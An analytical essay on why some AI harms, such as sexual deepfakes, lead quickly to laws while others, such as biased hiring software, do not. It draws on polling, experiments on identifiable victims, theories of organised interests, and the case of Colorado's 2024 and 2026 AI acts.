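Most bills never appear on the evening news. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that business usually prevails on issues that few voters follow. He compared how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulated hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. Many workers can lose their jobs in a takeover, but the public rarely paid attention to the rules. Political parties therefore had little to gain by fighting over them, and organised managers largely got the rules they wanted.

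Culpepper traces managers' influence less to campaign donations than to lobbying capacity and expertise. Legislators deferred to managers because few other people in the discussion understood the subject. Executive pay affected many of the same managers, but business had a harder time on that issue because it made voters angry.

Business can influence many parts of AI legislation because the public pays little attention to them. Few voters will ever have an opinion on how a bill should define a high-risk system, but a software vendor's lawyer will. Business does not always win on these issues, since firms sometimes want different things, and public attention does not guarantee a good law.

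### Worry about AI and votes about AI

Polls suggest that AI should already be a prominent public issue. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC, reported that 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) found this pattern in all five surveys it compared. In a Quinnipiac University poll from September, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, a Gallup report (Saad, 2026), found that 27 percent of workers feared technology could make their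 jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year.

All of these questions measure concern. A poll question about AI gets people thinking about AI, and they can say it worries them without weighing it against other issues. Salience is easier to see when people have to choose between issues, and AI then ranks much lower. Just before the midterms, an AP-NORC survey put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The economy, health care and the Iran war led the Gallup ranking that Saad (2026) published the same week in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*. Inflation had been Americans' most important issue for four years and reached a new high in October, according to YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026). In May, health care costs, the deficit and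 inflation were among the problems that Americans rated as very big, as Shepard (2026) reported for the Pew Research Center in *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems*.

Politicians care about the second kind of question because it is closer to how people vote. Suppose, with invented figures, that 73 of every 100 voters worry about AI and 1% of them would switch their vote over it. That is less than one vote. If only five of the 100 face higher electricity bills but a fifth of them would switch their vote over that, it is one vote.

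AI was constantly in the news in September 2026. An Anthropic engineer resigned with a public warning about the race between the leading labs, and the chief executives of several AI companies backed a call to slow down. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) also reported that Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, had called for mandatory safeguards. Worry about AI was rising in Britain too, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. But Care2's campaign petition, *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, reported that President Trump had no concerns about extinction and that the Speaker of the House said Congress should not rush to regulate. Six weeks later, AI still ranked well behind the cost of living as an issue.

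Data centers were the most prominent AI issue in the midterm campaigns, probably because voters connected them to the cost of living. Candidates who attacked data centers were also talking about electricity bills, which voters already ranked among their top concerns. They could not as easily connect extinction or biased hiring software to such concerns.

Climate campaigners have faced the same gap between concern and salience for years. Drawing on her time leading a progressive polling firm, Deiseroth (2026) writes in *I know a misleading climate poll when I see one* that general messages about climate change always test well but do not necessarily help the politicians who use them.

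*UK AI Compass*, a British survey report, offers weak evidence that worry about AI moves votes. It found that the voters who have left the governing Labour Party are the most worried about AI. But people who are gloomy about the country in general might both worry about AI and leave Labour, so worry about AI may not be why they left.

### Which harms make people act

The harms that frighten people most are not always the ones they will act on. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, set out to measure this gap. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the group wrote that most people say they are worried about AI but very few join a campaign.

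Its randomised trial, from March 2026, had 3,467 British adults read about AI harms and scored each harm by how willing they were to act on it. Environmental damage scored highest at 100, job losses scored 58, damage to human relationships 38, and human extinction lowest at 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act on harms happening now, and on behalf of others, especially those they felt responsible for.

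These rankings partly reflect the news at the time. Anger about child safety surged in participants' written answers during the week when the scandal over fake nude images from Grok, xAI's chatbot, peaked. Which issue ranks first also depends on the question. The lab found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat, according to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*, a report on a London protest. Signing a petition at the end of a survey also takes much less effort than going to a meeting or changing a vote.

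*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a similar test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Extinction came last again, but jobs and children came first, so the two studies' results differ on how well job losses mobilise people. The paper suggests three reasons why messages about extinction do badly: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, they find it hard to imagine very rapid change, and a story in which everyone dies has no victim to rescue. All three are plausible, but a ranking of messages cannot show which is responsible.

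Some critics of extinction warnings worry that such talk draws attention away from the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about AI as a threat to humanity became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias. They also remained more worried about present harms than about future ones (Neuroscience News, *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*).

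So one worry does not seem to displace another in a person's mind. But time is more limited in a half-hour broadcast, as the Olympics study showed, and in a legislature's calendar. Extinction warnings could still displace coverage of biased software, or a bill about it, without changing anyone's opinion, and the experiments did not test for that.

### Whether to make AI a louder issue

Many campaigners conclude that they should raise AI's salience. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin (2026) argues that large majorities already want AI developed more carefully but do not yet see the issue as important enough. He urges readers to talk to friends, post online and contact their representatives. He thinks politicians particularly fear being blamed for a disaster they had been warned about.

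Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks this strategy is likely to backfire. AI's effects spread through complicated systems, so voters cannot easily tell what AI has caused. In *Seductive Salience*, he predicts that once AI job losses become a major issue, people will blame AI for unemployment from any source. Politicians will fit AI into the arguments they already make, as Bernie Sanders has done with his arguments about corporate power. Support for a rule will then rise and fall with the economy or the popularity of whoever adopted it, regardless of the underlying risk.

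Leicht also objects that loud politics produces imprecise laws, and that on some subjects a roughly right law can do more harm than good. He gives frontier regulation as a likely example, because heavy-handed rules could lead companies to keep their strongest models inside the lab, where the public has less influence over them. He calls the national data center pause that Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed an ineffective version of a bad idea, and says that even sympathetic people defend it only as a way to send a message.

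He accepts that public attention can help block policies. Proposals in Congress for preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject, failed when groups as different as Nashville musicians and people who fear that AI could cause human extinction opposed them. He also thinks that large-scale support for displaced workers could never pass without public attention. But for policies that need precision, he wants the two sides to compromise early and in private, and even to use political money to discourage candidates from raising the subject. If an issue is bound to attract wide attention anyway, he wants good proposals ready for politicians to adopt.

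One objection is that this keeps the public out of a decision that affects everyone. Leicht admits that this troubles him, but answers that elected officials are entitled to try to solve a problem during their terms, and that voters can then judge what they did. Eisensee and Strömberg describe the same dilemma in foreign policy. If politicians follow the public's moods, policy depends on events like the Simpson trial, but shielding them from those moods makes them less accountable.

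Culpepper's findings suggest another objection, that companies may end up writing the rules if few voters are watching. Leicht replies that a company that blocks every compromise invites harsher, populist rules later, so it has good reason to settle now. He adds that supporters of regulation, unlike the early campaigners against tobacco, are well funded and have access to policymakers. But his reply works only if companies expect the public to start paying attention. If advocates promised to keep the issue quiet, a company would lose little by refusing to deal, so Leicht's quiet bargaining depends on somebody outside it who might raise the issue publicly.

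AI laws so far provide some evidence for each side. Few voters backed Colorado's detailed 2024 discrimination act, and it never took effect. Vocal local voters won outright bans on data centers, while Ohio's more precise data center tariff came out of a technical proceeding.

In Brazil, Felca's video gave publicity to a bill on children's online safety that was already in Congress. Laws like that can outlast the attention that produced them. Akehurst (2026), in *Did the 2026 heatwaves move public opinion?*, revives the economist Anthony Downs's 1972 argument that public interest in a problem surges and then fades, while the institutions set up at its peak carry on. British climate policy has largely followed this pattern, with many targets still in place years after public attention moved elsewhere.

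Even a bill that is already written needs a burst of public attention to pass. American legislators have had draft bills on automated hiring decisions for years, but no story about a rejected applicant has reached an audience as large as Felca's.

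## What changes when a victim has a name

Sympathy is the usual explanation for why one person's story moves lawmakers when figures about thousands do not. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic example in a 1968 essay. If a six-year-old girl needed an expensive operation to live until Christmas, he wrote, strangers would flood the post office with small change for her. But few would weep or give money if they read that, without a new tax, hospitals would decay and slightly more patients would die.

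Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect. It is hard to test, because a name or a photograph also tells people other things about the victim, such as her age, that may affect their response. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, avoided this problem by identifying victims only by number. They gave 76 students $10 each, then had them draw cards that let half keep the money and made the other half hand it back. Each student who kept the money could share it with one who had lost it. Some drew their partner's number just before deciding how much to give, and others just after. Nobody ever learned who the partner was. Those who drew the number first gave $3.42 on average, and the others gave $2.12.

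In a second experiment, 234 people at places such as Pittsburgh's airport could donate to Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses. Those told by letter that the charity had already chosen the family it would help gave $2.93 on average, and those told it had yet to choose gave $2.33.

In the best-known experiment, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006, *Sympathy and callousness*) paid 121 people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 to complete a survey, then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. People who saw a picture and short description of one African girl gave $2.83 on average, while those who read figures about hunger gave $1.17. Other participants first read a short explanation of this difference. They gave $1.36 to the girl and $1.26 after reading the figures, so the explanation made people less generous to the girl and hardly raised giving in response to the figures.

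### How the finding fared

Larger studies have mostly failed to find the effect. *The identifiable victim effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) pooled 41 results from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. In the photograph experiment, a correlation of that size would have meant a difference of about 20 cents instead of $1.66. The effect was reliable mainly under particular conditions, such as when the appeal showed a photograph of a poor child who bore little responsibility for the need. It was almost zero in the largest study, which had 12,802 participants.

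Journals tend to publish experiments that find an effect and reject those that do not, which inflates averages like this one. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, adjusted the pooled results for this bias and got a correlation of 0.002, equivalent to a difference of less than a cent in the photograph experiment. They also repeated that experiment in a modified form and found no difference between responses to the girl and responses to the figures. Their repeat is the only replication listed in FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.

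In an experiment published in 2005, Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked 120 people how much they would give to save either one sick child or a group of eight, with or without names and pictures. A single identified child drew the most help. In 2024 another team reported a repeat with 2,003 Americans recruited online, a sample large enough to detect a far weaker effect than the original one. Neither the number of children nor the names and pictures made a difference to how much people said they would give, or to how upset or responsible they felt.

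These experiments tested short written appeals, and the donations in the last one were hypothetical. No experiment has reproduced days of television coverage like that of Jessica McClure, a toddler who fell down a well in Texas in 1987 and whose family received over $700,000 from the public. News coverage alone could explain the money, because viewers had heard about her but not about the other children in danger that week. Her case therefore does not show that people care more about individuals as such.

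Sympathy for a named person is therefore a weak explanation of why some harms lead to laws and others do not. The failed replications also weaken one proposed explanation of why warnings about human extinction persuade so few people, which is that they offer no victim to rescue. Legislators may still act on the belief that a victim's face wins votes. Named victims may also matter in ways that donation experiments do not measure.

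### What a story does for a bill

*The power of victim narrative* (Reed, Hanzelin and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments in which people read a proposed law with or without a victim's story. Petrova (2026) reports the details in *The psychological power of naming legislation after victims*. In the first experiment, 112 students read a bill to restrict solitary confinement in juvenile detention, and half of them also read about Rosemary, a teenager who killed herself after six weeks in solitary. Everyone who read her story voted for the bill, compared with about three quarters of the others. In the second, 194 adults read a bill to monitor people on parole for drugs and alcohol. Support was about 60 percent without a story and nearly 80 percent when the text described a teenager killed in a crash caused by an intoxicated driver. The third, with 365 students, tested the name and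 the story separately. The story raised support, but the name by itself made no significant difference. Participants had to understand a bill to support it, but they gave up nothing by doing so.

UTEP's *Why Laws Named After Tragedies Win Public Support* (2026), a press release from Reed's university, attributes the result to sympathy. The second experiment fits that explanation, but in the third, readers of the story felt more sympathy and this did not explain their extra support. The first experiment suggests another reason. Some students who had not read Rosemary's story opposed the bill because they thought it promoted solitary confinement, and nobody who had read it made that mistake. A story can tell people what a bill is for, which helps a bill on sexual deepfakes much more than a bill on "high-risk systems" that is hard to explain without legal knowledge. However, these samples are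 about as small as those of the early donation experiments, and the bills were already popular.

*Driving Public Support* (Socia, 2022) used a larger sample of 1,000 American adults, who read about a bill against using a phone while driving. The bill was either unnamed or named after a pedestrian killed by a distracted driver, and Socia varied the victim's race, sex and age. Naming the bill raised support overall, but only for some kinds of victim, and the results suggest that Black women now draw more support than white women. The named versions also described a death, while the unnamed one mentioned only recent accidents, so the effects of the name and the story are again hard to separate.

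In *What's in a Name?*, Fanarraga (2020) found 47 federal laws from 1990 to 2019 that are named after victims and address what happened to them. Twenty-six had already failed at least once as bills with much the same text but no victim's name. Three had appeared in Congress before the victim was harmed. For example, Ryan Haight died in 2001 after buying painkillers from an internet pharmacy, and the 2008 law named after him grew out of a 1999 bill. Fanarraga concludes that lawmakers mostly use victims to pass bills they already wanted.

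She studied only laws that passed, so she cannot tell how many bills with a victim's name failed. Many bills without a name also fail a few times before they pass. The names evidently did not make Congress act faster, since these laws took an average of 286 days from introduction to enactment, compared with 213 for all laws. Nearly five years usually passed between the harm and the first bill that mentioned the victim. Victims or their families had campaigned in 71 percent of the cases, and about three quarters of the victims were white. A family without the time, money or contacts to campaign for years is less likely to end up with a law, however moving its story.

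### The drug deaths of 1937

A harm can also lead to a law without any one victim becoming famous. Carpenter and Sin (2007) write in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* that scholars commonly trace new regulatory laws to crises, tragedies or scandals. They examine the American Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 as a case.

In the autumn of 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new antibacterial drug, dissolved in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The law did not require the company to test it for safety. Seventy-one adults and 34 children died, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. The Food and Drug Administration had so little power that it could pursue the company only for mislabelling, since "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol. Congress had been debating a stronger law for years and had settled most of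 the arguments by 1937, but it was not acting. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts how the deaths hastened the bill's passage. The new act required companies to submit evidence that a drug was safe before they sold it.

The cause was easy to trace, because people died soon after drinking from a bottle that one company had made. The children's mothers wrote to President Roosevelt, and women's organisations campaigned for the strongest possible bill, according to the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group. FDA staff were also ready to use the opening. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Carpenter's later history of the agency, describes his evidence that they exploited opportunities to expand their influence. These circumstances could explain the law without any special sympathy for individual victims. Cases like this one also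 cannot show how often a disaster produces a law, because a list of laws that followed tragedies leaves out tragedies that led to none.

### Elliston Berry and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Elliston Berry was 14 when a classmate used AI to make nude images of her. She testified to senators in June 2024, the month two of them introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2 the following April, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. Brookings' *Addressing overlooked AI harms beyond the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) contrasts this with the Algorithmic Accountability Act. That bill, which would make companies assess their automated decision systems for bias and other risks, has stalled since it was first proposed in 2019.

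Berry could see the images, and she knew who had made them. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images or threaten to, and it requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The Federal Trade Commission has been able to enforce the removal rule since May 2026. The law depends on victims knowing that they are victims. The Algorithmic Accountability Act could not rely on victims, because people whom a biased system turns down seldom know to complain. It would instead put a duty on every company that uses such systems, even if nobody has complained, and this makes it more expensive and easier to oppose.

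The bill had advantages besides Berry's testimony. It concerned the privacy of minors, which both parties had wanted to protect for years, and it had the public support of Melania Trump, who had campaigned against cyberbullying. Most states had also passed deepfake laws by the time the House voted. Brookings thinks the bill probably moved faster than others because the harm was visible, emotional and easy to explain. That is plausible, but the two bills differ in so many ways that nobody can say how much the testimony contributed.

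### Europe's two decisions in one law

The European Union provides a closer comparison because the same legislators dealt with both kinds of harm in one law. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the AI Act to make European business more competitive, as it explains in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). In January 2026, users of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok generated thousands of nude images of real people, including minors. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban on "nudifier" tools, which make such images, to this scandal. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who helped steer the bill, called the ban a key part of Parliament's negotiating position, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

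Negotiators agreed on the package in May, about four months after the scandal, and members of the European Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The same package delayed the rules on high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, now have until 2 December 2027, according to European Outdoor Group's notice to its member companies, *Council final green light on AI Omnibus*. That is more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the rules.

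The difference in visibility is probably not the whole explanation. Parliament said the delay was meant to avoid legal uncertainty for companies, and a ban on a few disreputable tools is much simpler to write than rules for hiring software. But the ban shows which features of a harm make quick action possible. The victims could recognise themselves in the images, and the public could connect the images to one chatbot, Grok, which had a famous owner. Small and Loewenstein found in other work that people feel angrier at an identifiable wrongdoer than at an unidentified one. Like the donation experiments, that finding should be treated with caution until others repeat it.

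The AI Act's ban covers AI systems that make realistic sexual images of "an identifiable natural person" without explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Fines run up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The week before the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). A day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026).

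### Which harms reach a court

An identifiable victim can also sue, which forces a company to answer even if no legislature acts. *Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) compares the harms reported in the AI Incident Database, a public collection, with the disputes that federal judges write about. Yu and Hutson searched a government archive for court opinions that mention artificial intelligence in their first ten pages, and kept the 559 in which AI was central to the dispute. The opinions date from 2006 to April 2026, and a language model sorted most of them by subject.

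| Subject | Share of reported incidents | Share of court opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and unequal performance | 14.9% | 4.7% |
| Privacy | 7.7% | 9.2% |
| Intellectual property | 0.2% (closest match) | 28.8% |
| Safety failures and limitations of AI systems | 26.4% | No clear counterpart |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 8.5% | No clear counterpart |

The categories do not match exactly, and privacy means somewhat different things in the two collections, but the gap on discrimination is large. The database has 147 discrimination incidents, while only 22 opinions concern discrimination, compared with 135 on intellectual property. A novelist who finds that a developer copied her books can point to the books and to a copyright statute written for that purpose, but a rejected applicant has no similar evidence.

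Yu and Hutson conclude that whether a harm reaches a court depends less on how often AI causes it than on whether it fits an existing law. They argue that people who sue over discrimination often have to prove that somebody intended it, which is very difficult when a program made the decision. Claims under the Constitution do require this proof, but federal employment law also allows claims based on unequal results. Brookings notes that the federal government has been rolling back this standard. Arbitration clauses send other disputes to private hearings, and many small claims are hard to combine into one class action because each person's circumstances differ.

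The search missed opinions that mention only an "algorithm" or an "automated decision system", as many about hiring or housing probably do, so the true share of discrimination cases may be higher. The database probably understates discrimination too, because its incident reports come largely from the news, where hidden harms seldom appear.

### Applicants who never find out and jobs that never exist

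One of the 22 opinions concerns iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The case began with an applicant who was rejected immediately, applied again with a later date of birth and got an interview. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued, and the company settled in 2023 for $365,000. Her test worked because the software used a fixed age limit. If a program weighs hundreds of details, a second application might score differently for many reasons, and one applicant could learn little from it.

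Derek Mobley's case against Workday, which makes hiring software, is broader. He claims that employers using the software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, sometimes within hours of his applying. In 2025 a federal judge provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join his age claim, which lets lawyers notify people who may never have suspected anything. One known victim can help identify others this way, but only if someone is persistent enough to bring a case and a court lets it proceed. Brookings notes that applicants have no legal right to a specific explanation of a rejection, and proposes stronger protection for employees who report biased systems, since they often see the evidence first.

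People whom employers would have hired if AI had not done the work are harder still to identify. Suppose a firm used to hire ten graduates a year and now hires four because AI does their routine work. It has fired nobody, and it received no applications for the six jobs it did not advertise. The firm cannot know which six people lost out, and neither can the unemployed graduates, since any of them might have failed to get the job anyway.

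Only a statistical comparison can reveal this kind of loss. A researcher could compare the number of entry-level jobs with the number an earlier trend would predict. But that trend may not be a fair guide, since higher interest rates or earlier overhiring could explain part of any gap.

Politicians have so far proposed little for people in this position. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, searched more than 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Speeches about AI and work were rising but still made up less than 1 percent of the total in 2026. Of the responses speakers proposed, 55 percent were about investing in AI or helping firms adopt it, 22 percent about regulating or restricting it, 21 percent about training, and only 2 percent about compensating people who lose out. Chueri and Törnberg see this as a political debate about whether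 to adopt the technology, which has begun before its effects on jobs are settled. Compensation for people who were never hired would also be hard to design, because nobody could list them.

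## How organised interests decide what passes

The companies that sell the software have several associations to speak for them, while the graduates whom firms never hired have none. *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, explains why this is normal, even when the unrepresented side has much more to lose.

### Why the smaller side organises

A law benefits everyone it covers, whether or not they helped to pass it. In an example with invented figures, a bill would make five vendors of hiring software test their products for age bias. Each vendor would lose $2 million a year, or $10 million in total. A million older applicants would each gain an average of $25 a year from fairer chances of work, or $25 million in total. A lobbying campaign likely to succeed would cost either side $500,000.

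Any one of the five vendors would come out ahead even if it paid for the whole campaign against the bill. The applicants could fund a campaign for the bill with 50 cents each. But one applicant's 50 cents makes no noticeable difference to the bill's chances, and if the bill passes, she benefits whether she paid or not. Few applicants would pay even if all of them had heard of the bill.

Olson thought that large groups organise mainly when an organisation can compel people to pay or can offer members something that non-members do not get. A union bargains over wages, and AARP, the American association for older people, offers its members discounts and insurance. Such organisations can then lobby as well. Job applicants therefore depend on organisations that people joined for other reasons. FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a record of the lobbying on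 Colorado's discrimination bill, lists AARP, the American Civil Liberties Union and a teachers' union alongside Amazon and the security company ADT. AARP's lobbyist registered only to monitor the bill, the day before the Senate passed it.

### What organisation is worth

Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman put a number on the advantage in "Protection for Sale" (1994), a model of how lobbies influence import tariffs. The government in their model wants campaign contributions, but it also cares about the welfare of the whole public:

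government's payoff = contributions + (a × everyone's welfare)

The government values a dollar of public welfare *a* times as much as a dollar of contributions. Each organised group tells the government how much it will contribute under each possible policy. In the outcome that Grossman and Helpman study, a group offers one more dollar for every extra dollar that a policy is worth to it. The government therefore values a change worth a dollar to an organised group at 1 + *a*, counting 1 for the contribution and *a* for the gain in public welfare. It values the same change for an unorganised group at only *a*, because that group contributes nothing.

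If a is 0.5, the organised group's weight is 1.5 and the unorganised group's is 0.5, a ratio of three to one. The testing bill would then fail, because the applicants' $25 million gain counts as $12.5 million and the vendors' $10 million loss counts as $15 million. The applicants would have to gain more than $30 million for the bill to pass. If a were 5, the weights would be 6 and 5, and the bill would pass easily.

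Economists have tried to use American tariffs to estimate a, the weight a government gives public welfare relative to lobbies' contributions. Pinelopi Goldberg and Giovanni Maggi concluded in 1999 that welfare weighed many times more than contributions, which would mean that organising gains a group very little. Either lobbies are weaker than most people believe, or they get results by means other than money. Culpepper's work on quiet politics supports the second explanation, since he found that legislators deferred to managers who knew the subject. An organised group can also draft an amendment overnight, or warn a governor that an employer may leave the state.

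George Stigler went further in 1971, arguing that industries often want regulation and get it on terms that suit them, such as rules that keep out competitors. Some opponents of new AI laws rely on this argument. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) uses Olson and Stigler to predict that companies like Google will shape any AI statute meant to restrain them. Dickinson would rather leave judges to apply the general law on fraud and negligence. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, also opposes a central regulator, partly for reasons of political economy. He proposes that competing private bodies, overseen by government, certify developers who volunteer, and that these developers be shielded from lawsuits over misuse by their customers.

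Both proposals would make it harder for a large company to capture a single agency. But organised groups also lobby for legislatures to do nothing, and general law mostly helps people who know that somebody has harmed them.

In Sam Peltzman's 1976 revision of Stigler's theory, a politician favours an industry only until further favours would lose more support among consumers than they would gain from the industry. Neither side gets everything it wants, but the better organised side gets more.

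### Four kinds of politics

James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, argued in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) that the kind of political contest a policy produces depends on whether its costs and its benefits are each concentrated or diffuse.

| Benefits of the policy | Costs of the policy | Wilson's term | An AI harm that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse | Diffuse | Majoritarian politics | Sexual deepfakes, when the law punishes only the people who make them |
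| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest-group politics | Use of recorded music to train AI without permission |
| Concentrated | Diffuse | Client politics | Higher household electricity bills, when utilities spread the cost of serving data centers |
| Diffuse | Concentrated | Entrepreneurial politics | Algorithmic discrimination in hiring |

Anyone could become the subject of a sexual deepfake, taxpayers share the cost of prosecutions, and the people who make the images have no trade association to lobby for them. In the dispute over music, record companies and AI developers can both afford lawyers, so neither side wins just because the other has no representation.

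The categories depend on what people believe a policy costs them, and those beliefs can change. For example, campaigning against data centers became worthwhile for candidates only once households linked them to their electricity bills.

Entrepreneurial politics is the hardest kind to win. It needs a politician or campaigner who will work for people who are not organised and can hold the public's attention long enough to overcome organised opponents. Wilson's theory therefore allows for laws that Olson's would rule out, but these laws depend on particular people and may not last.

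### Colorado's two-year fight

Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of Colorado's Senate, took on that job for algorithmic discrimination. Legislators introduced his bill on 10 April 2024, and both chambers had passed it by 8 May. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about things like jobs, loans and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May, though he said he had reservations, and it was to take effect in February 2026.

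Almost immediately, Polis, Rodriguez and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, signed a letter promising to revise the law in response to the technology industry's concerns (KUNC, *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law*, 2026). An attempt to revise it failed in the 2025 regular session. That August, Polis added the subject to a special session he had called mainly to close a $750 million gap in the state budget. Industry groups backed one bill to replace the 2024 law and consumer advocates backed another (Oduro, *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power*, 2025).

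On the Sunday of that session, consumer advocates, unions and some technology companies reached a tentative deal. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that it fell apart on Monday, mainly over how liable developers and deployers should be when their systems discriminate. Rodriguez told the Senate that business groups, labour and educators had agreed but that the largest technology companies "don't like the liability." His co-sponsor, Brianna Titone, took her name off the bill in protest. The legislature passed only a delay, to 30 June 2026. Supporters of delay included a US senator, two members of the US House and the mayor of Denver, all Democrats, according to News From The States (2026).

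The 2024 law would have taken effect without a new vote, so consumer groups only had to block changes, but they still could not prevent its postponement. Oduro points out that the delay gave industry another session in which to weaken the law or have it repealed. Delay costs a trade association little, because it employs lobbyists all year, but volunteers and small non-profits have to raise the money again.

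In October 2025 Polis appointed an 18-member working group to draft a replacement. The state Chamber of Commerce had recommended such a group. The working group included members from consumer organisations and business representatives, and its meetings were not fully public. In March 2026 it agreed unanimously on a draft, and Rodriguez then sponsored a nearly identical bill, SB 189. Labour and technology groups asked for amendments at the bill's first hearing but nobody testified against it, according to The Sum & Substance's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee* (2026). It passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

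President Trump's order of December 2025 had also put pressure on Colorado by criticising its law and creating a task force to sue states. On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal court to block the law. Two weeks later the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted that this was the department's first intervention against a state AI law. Weiser agreed to suspend enforcement until the court had ruled on xAI's request for an injunction. The court order also covers any law that replaced the original in that legislative session, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

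It is hard to tell how much each kind of pressure contributed. Rodriguez blamed both industry and the Trump administration. In the Kiowa County Press article *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026), he describes the lobbying money as massive but gives no total. In *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026), Levi and Ghaemmaghami think the governor was probably responding to the lawsuit and the federal order as well as to industry. The lawsuit cannot explain the new law's contents, because the working group published its draft before xAI sued. Polis had also appointed the group before Trump signed his order. Federal pressure may have made consumer groups more willing to settle. Polis needed less persuading than most, because he had doubted the law from the start and in 2025 supported a proposed federal ban on state AI regulation.

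### What consumers lost and kept

The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless the court stops it. It drops the word "discrimination" from companies' duties and mainly requires them to tell people when software has influenced a decision.

| | 2024 act, which never took effect | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers must use reasonable care | No such duty; other anti-discrimination laws still apply |
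| Checking systems | Deployers must run risk programmes and assess the systems' impact | No such duty |
| Reporting to the attorney general | Required | Not required |
| Telling people | Notice before the decision and an explanation after an unfavourable one | The same in outline, though a prominent public notice is enough beforehand; explanation within 30 days |
| Challenging a decision | Correct wrong data; appeal to a human where technically feasible | Correct wrong data; human review where commercially reasonable |
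| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem; this grace period ends in 2030 |

Suppose the 55-year-old applicant seeks a job in Colorado in 2027 and a covered program helps to reject her. The employer must explain the program's role and let her correct mistakes in her data, which is a real improvement on a form rejection. She may also get a person to reconsider her application, and that reviewer must not simply defer to the software. But if the program marks down older people, her own data may contain no mistake, and neither the vendor nor the employer has to look for the pattern. She cannot sue under the 2026 act, but she can still sue under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws, and the act requires courts to divide liability between developer and deployer according to fault.

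Organised sectors also secured exemptions. Most of the act does not apply to health providers and insurers covered by the federal medical privacy law. Other insurers mostly count as compliant if they follow an existing Colorado law on algorithms. One defence of these exemptions is that those businesses already have regulators. People applying for jobs at most other private employers have no comparable regulator checking hiring software for bias.

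### Industry's objections and the replies

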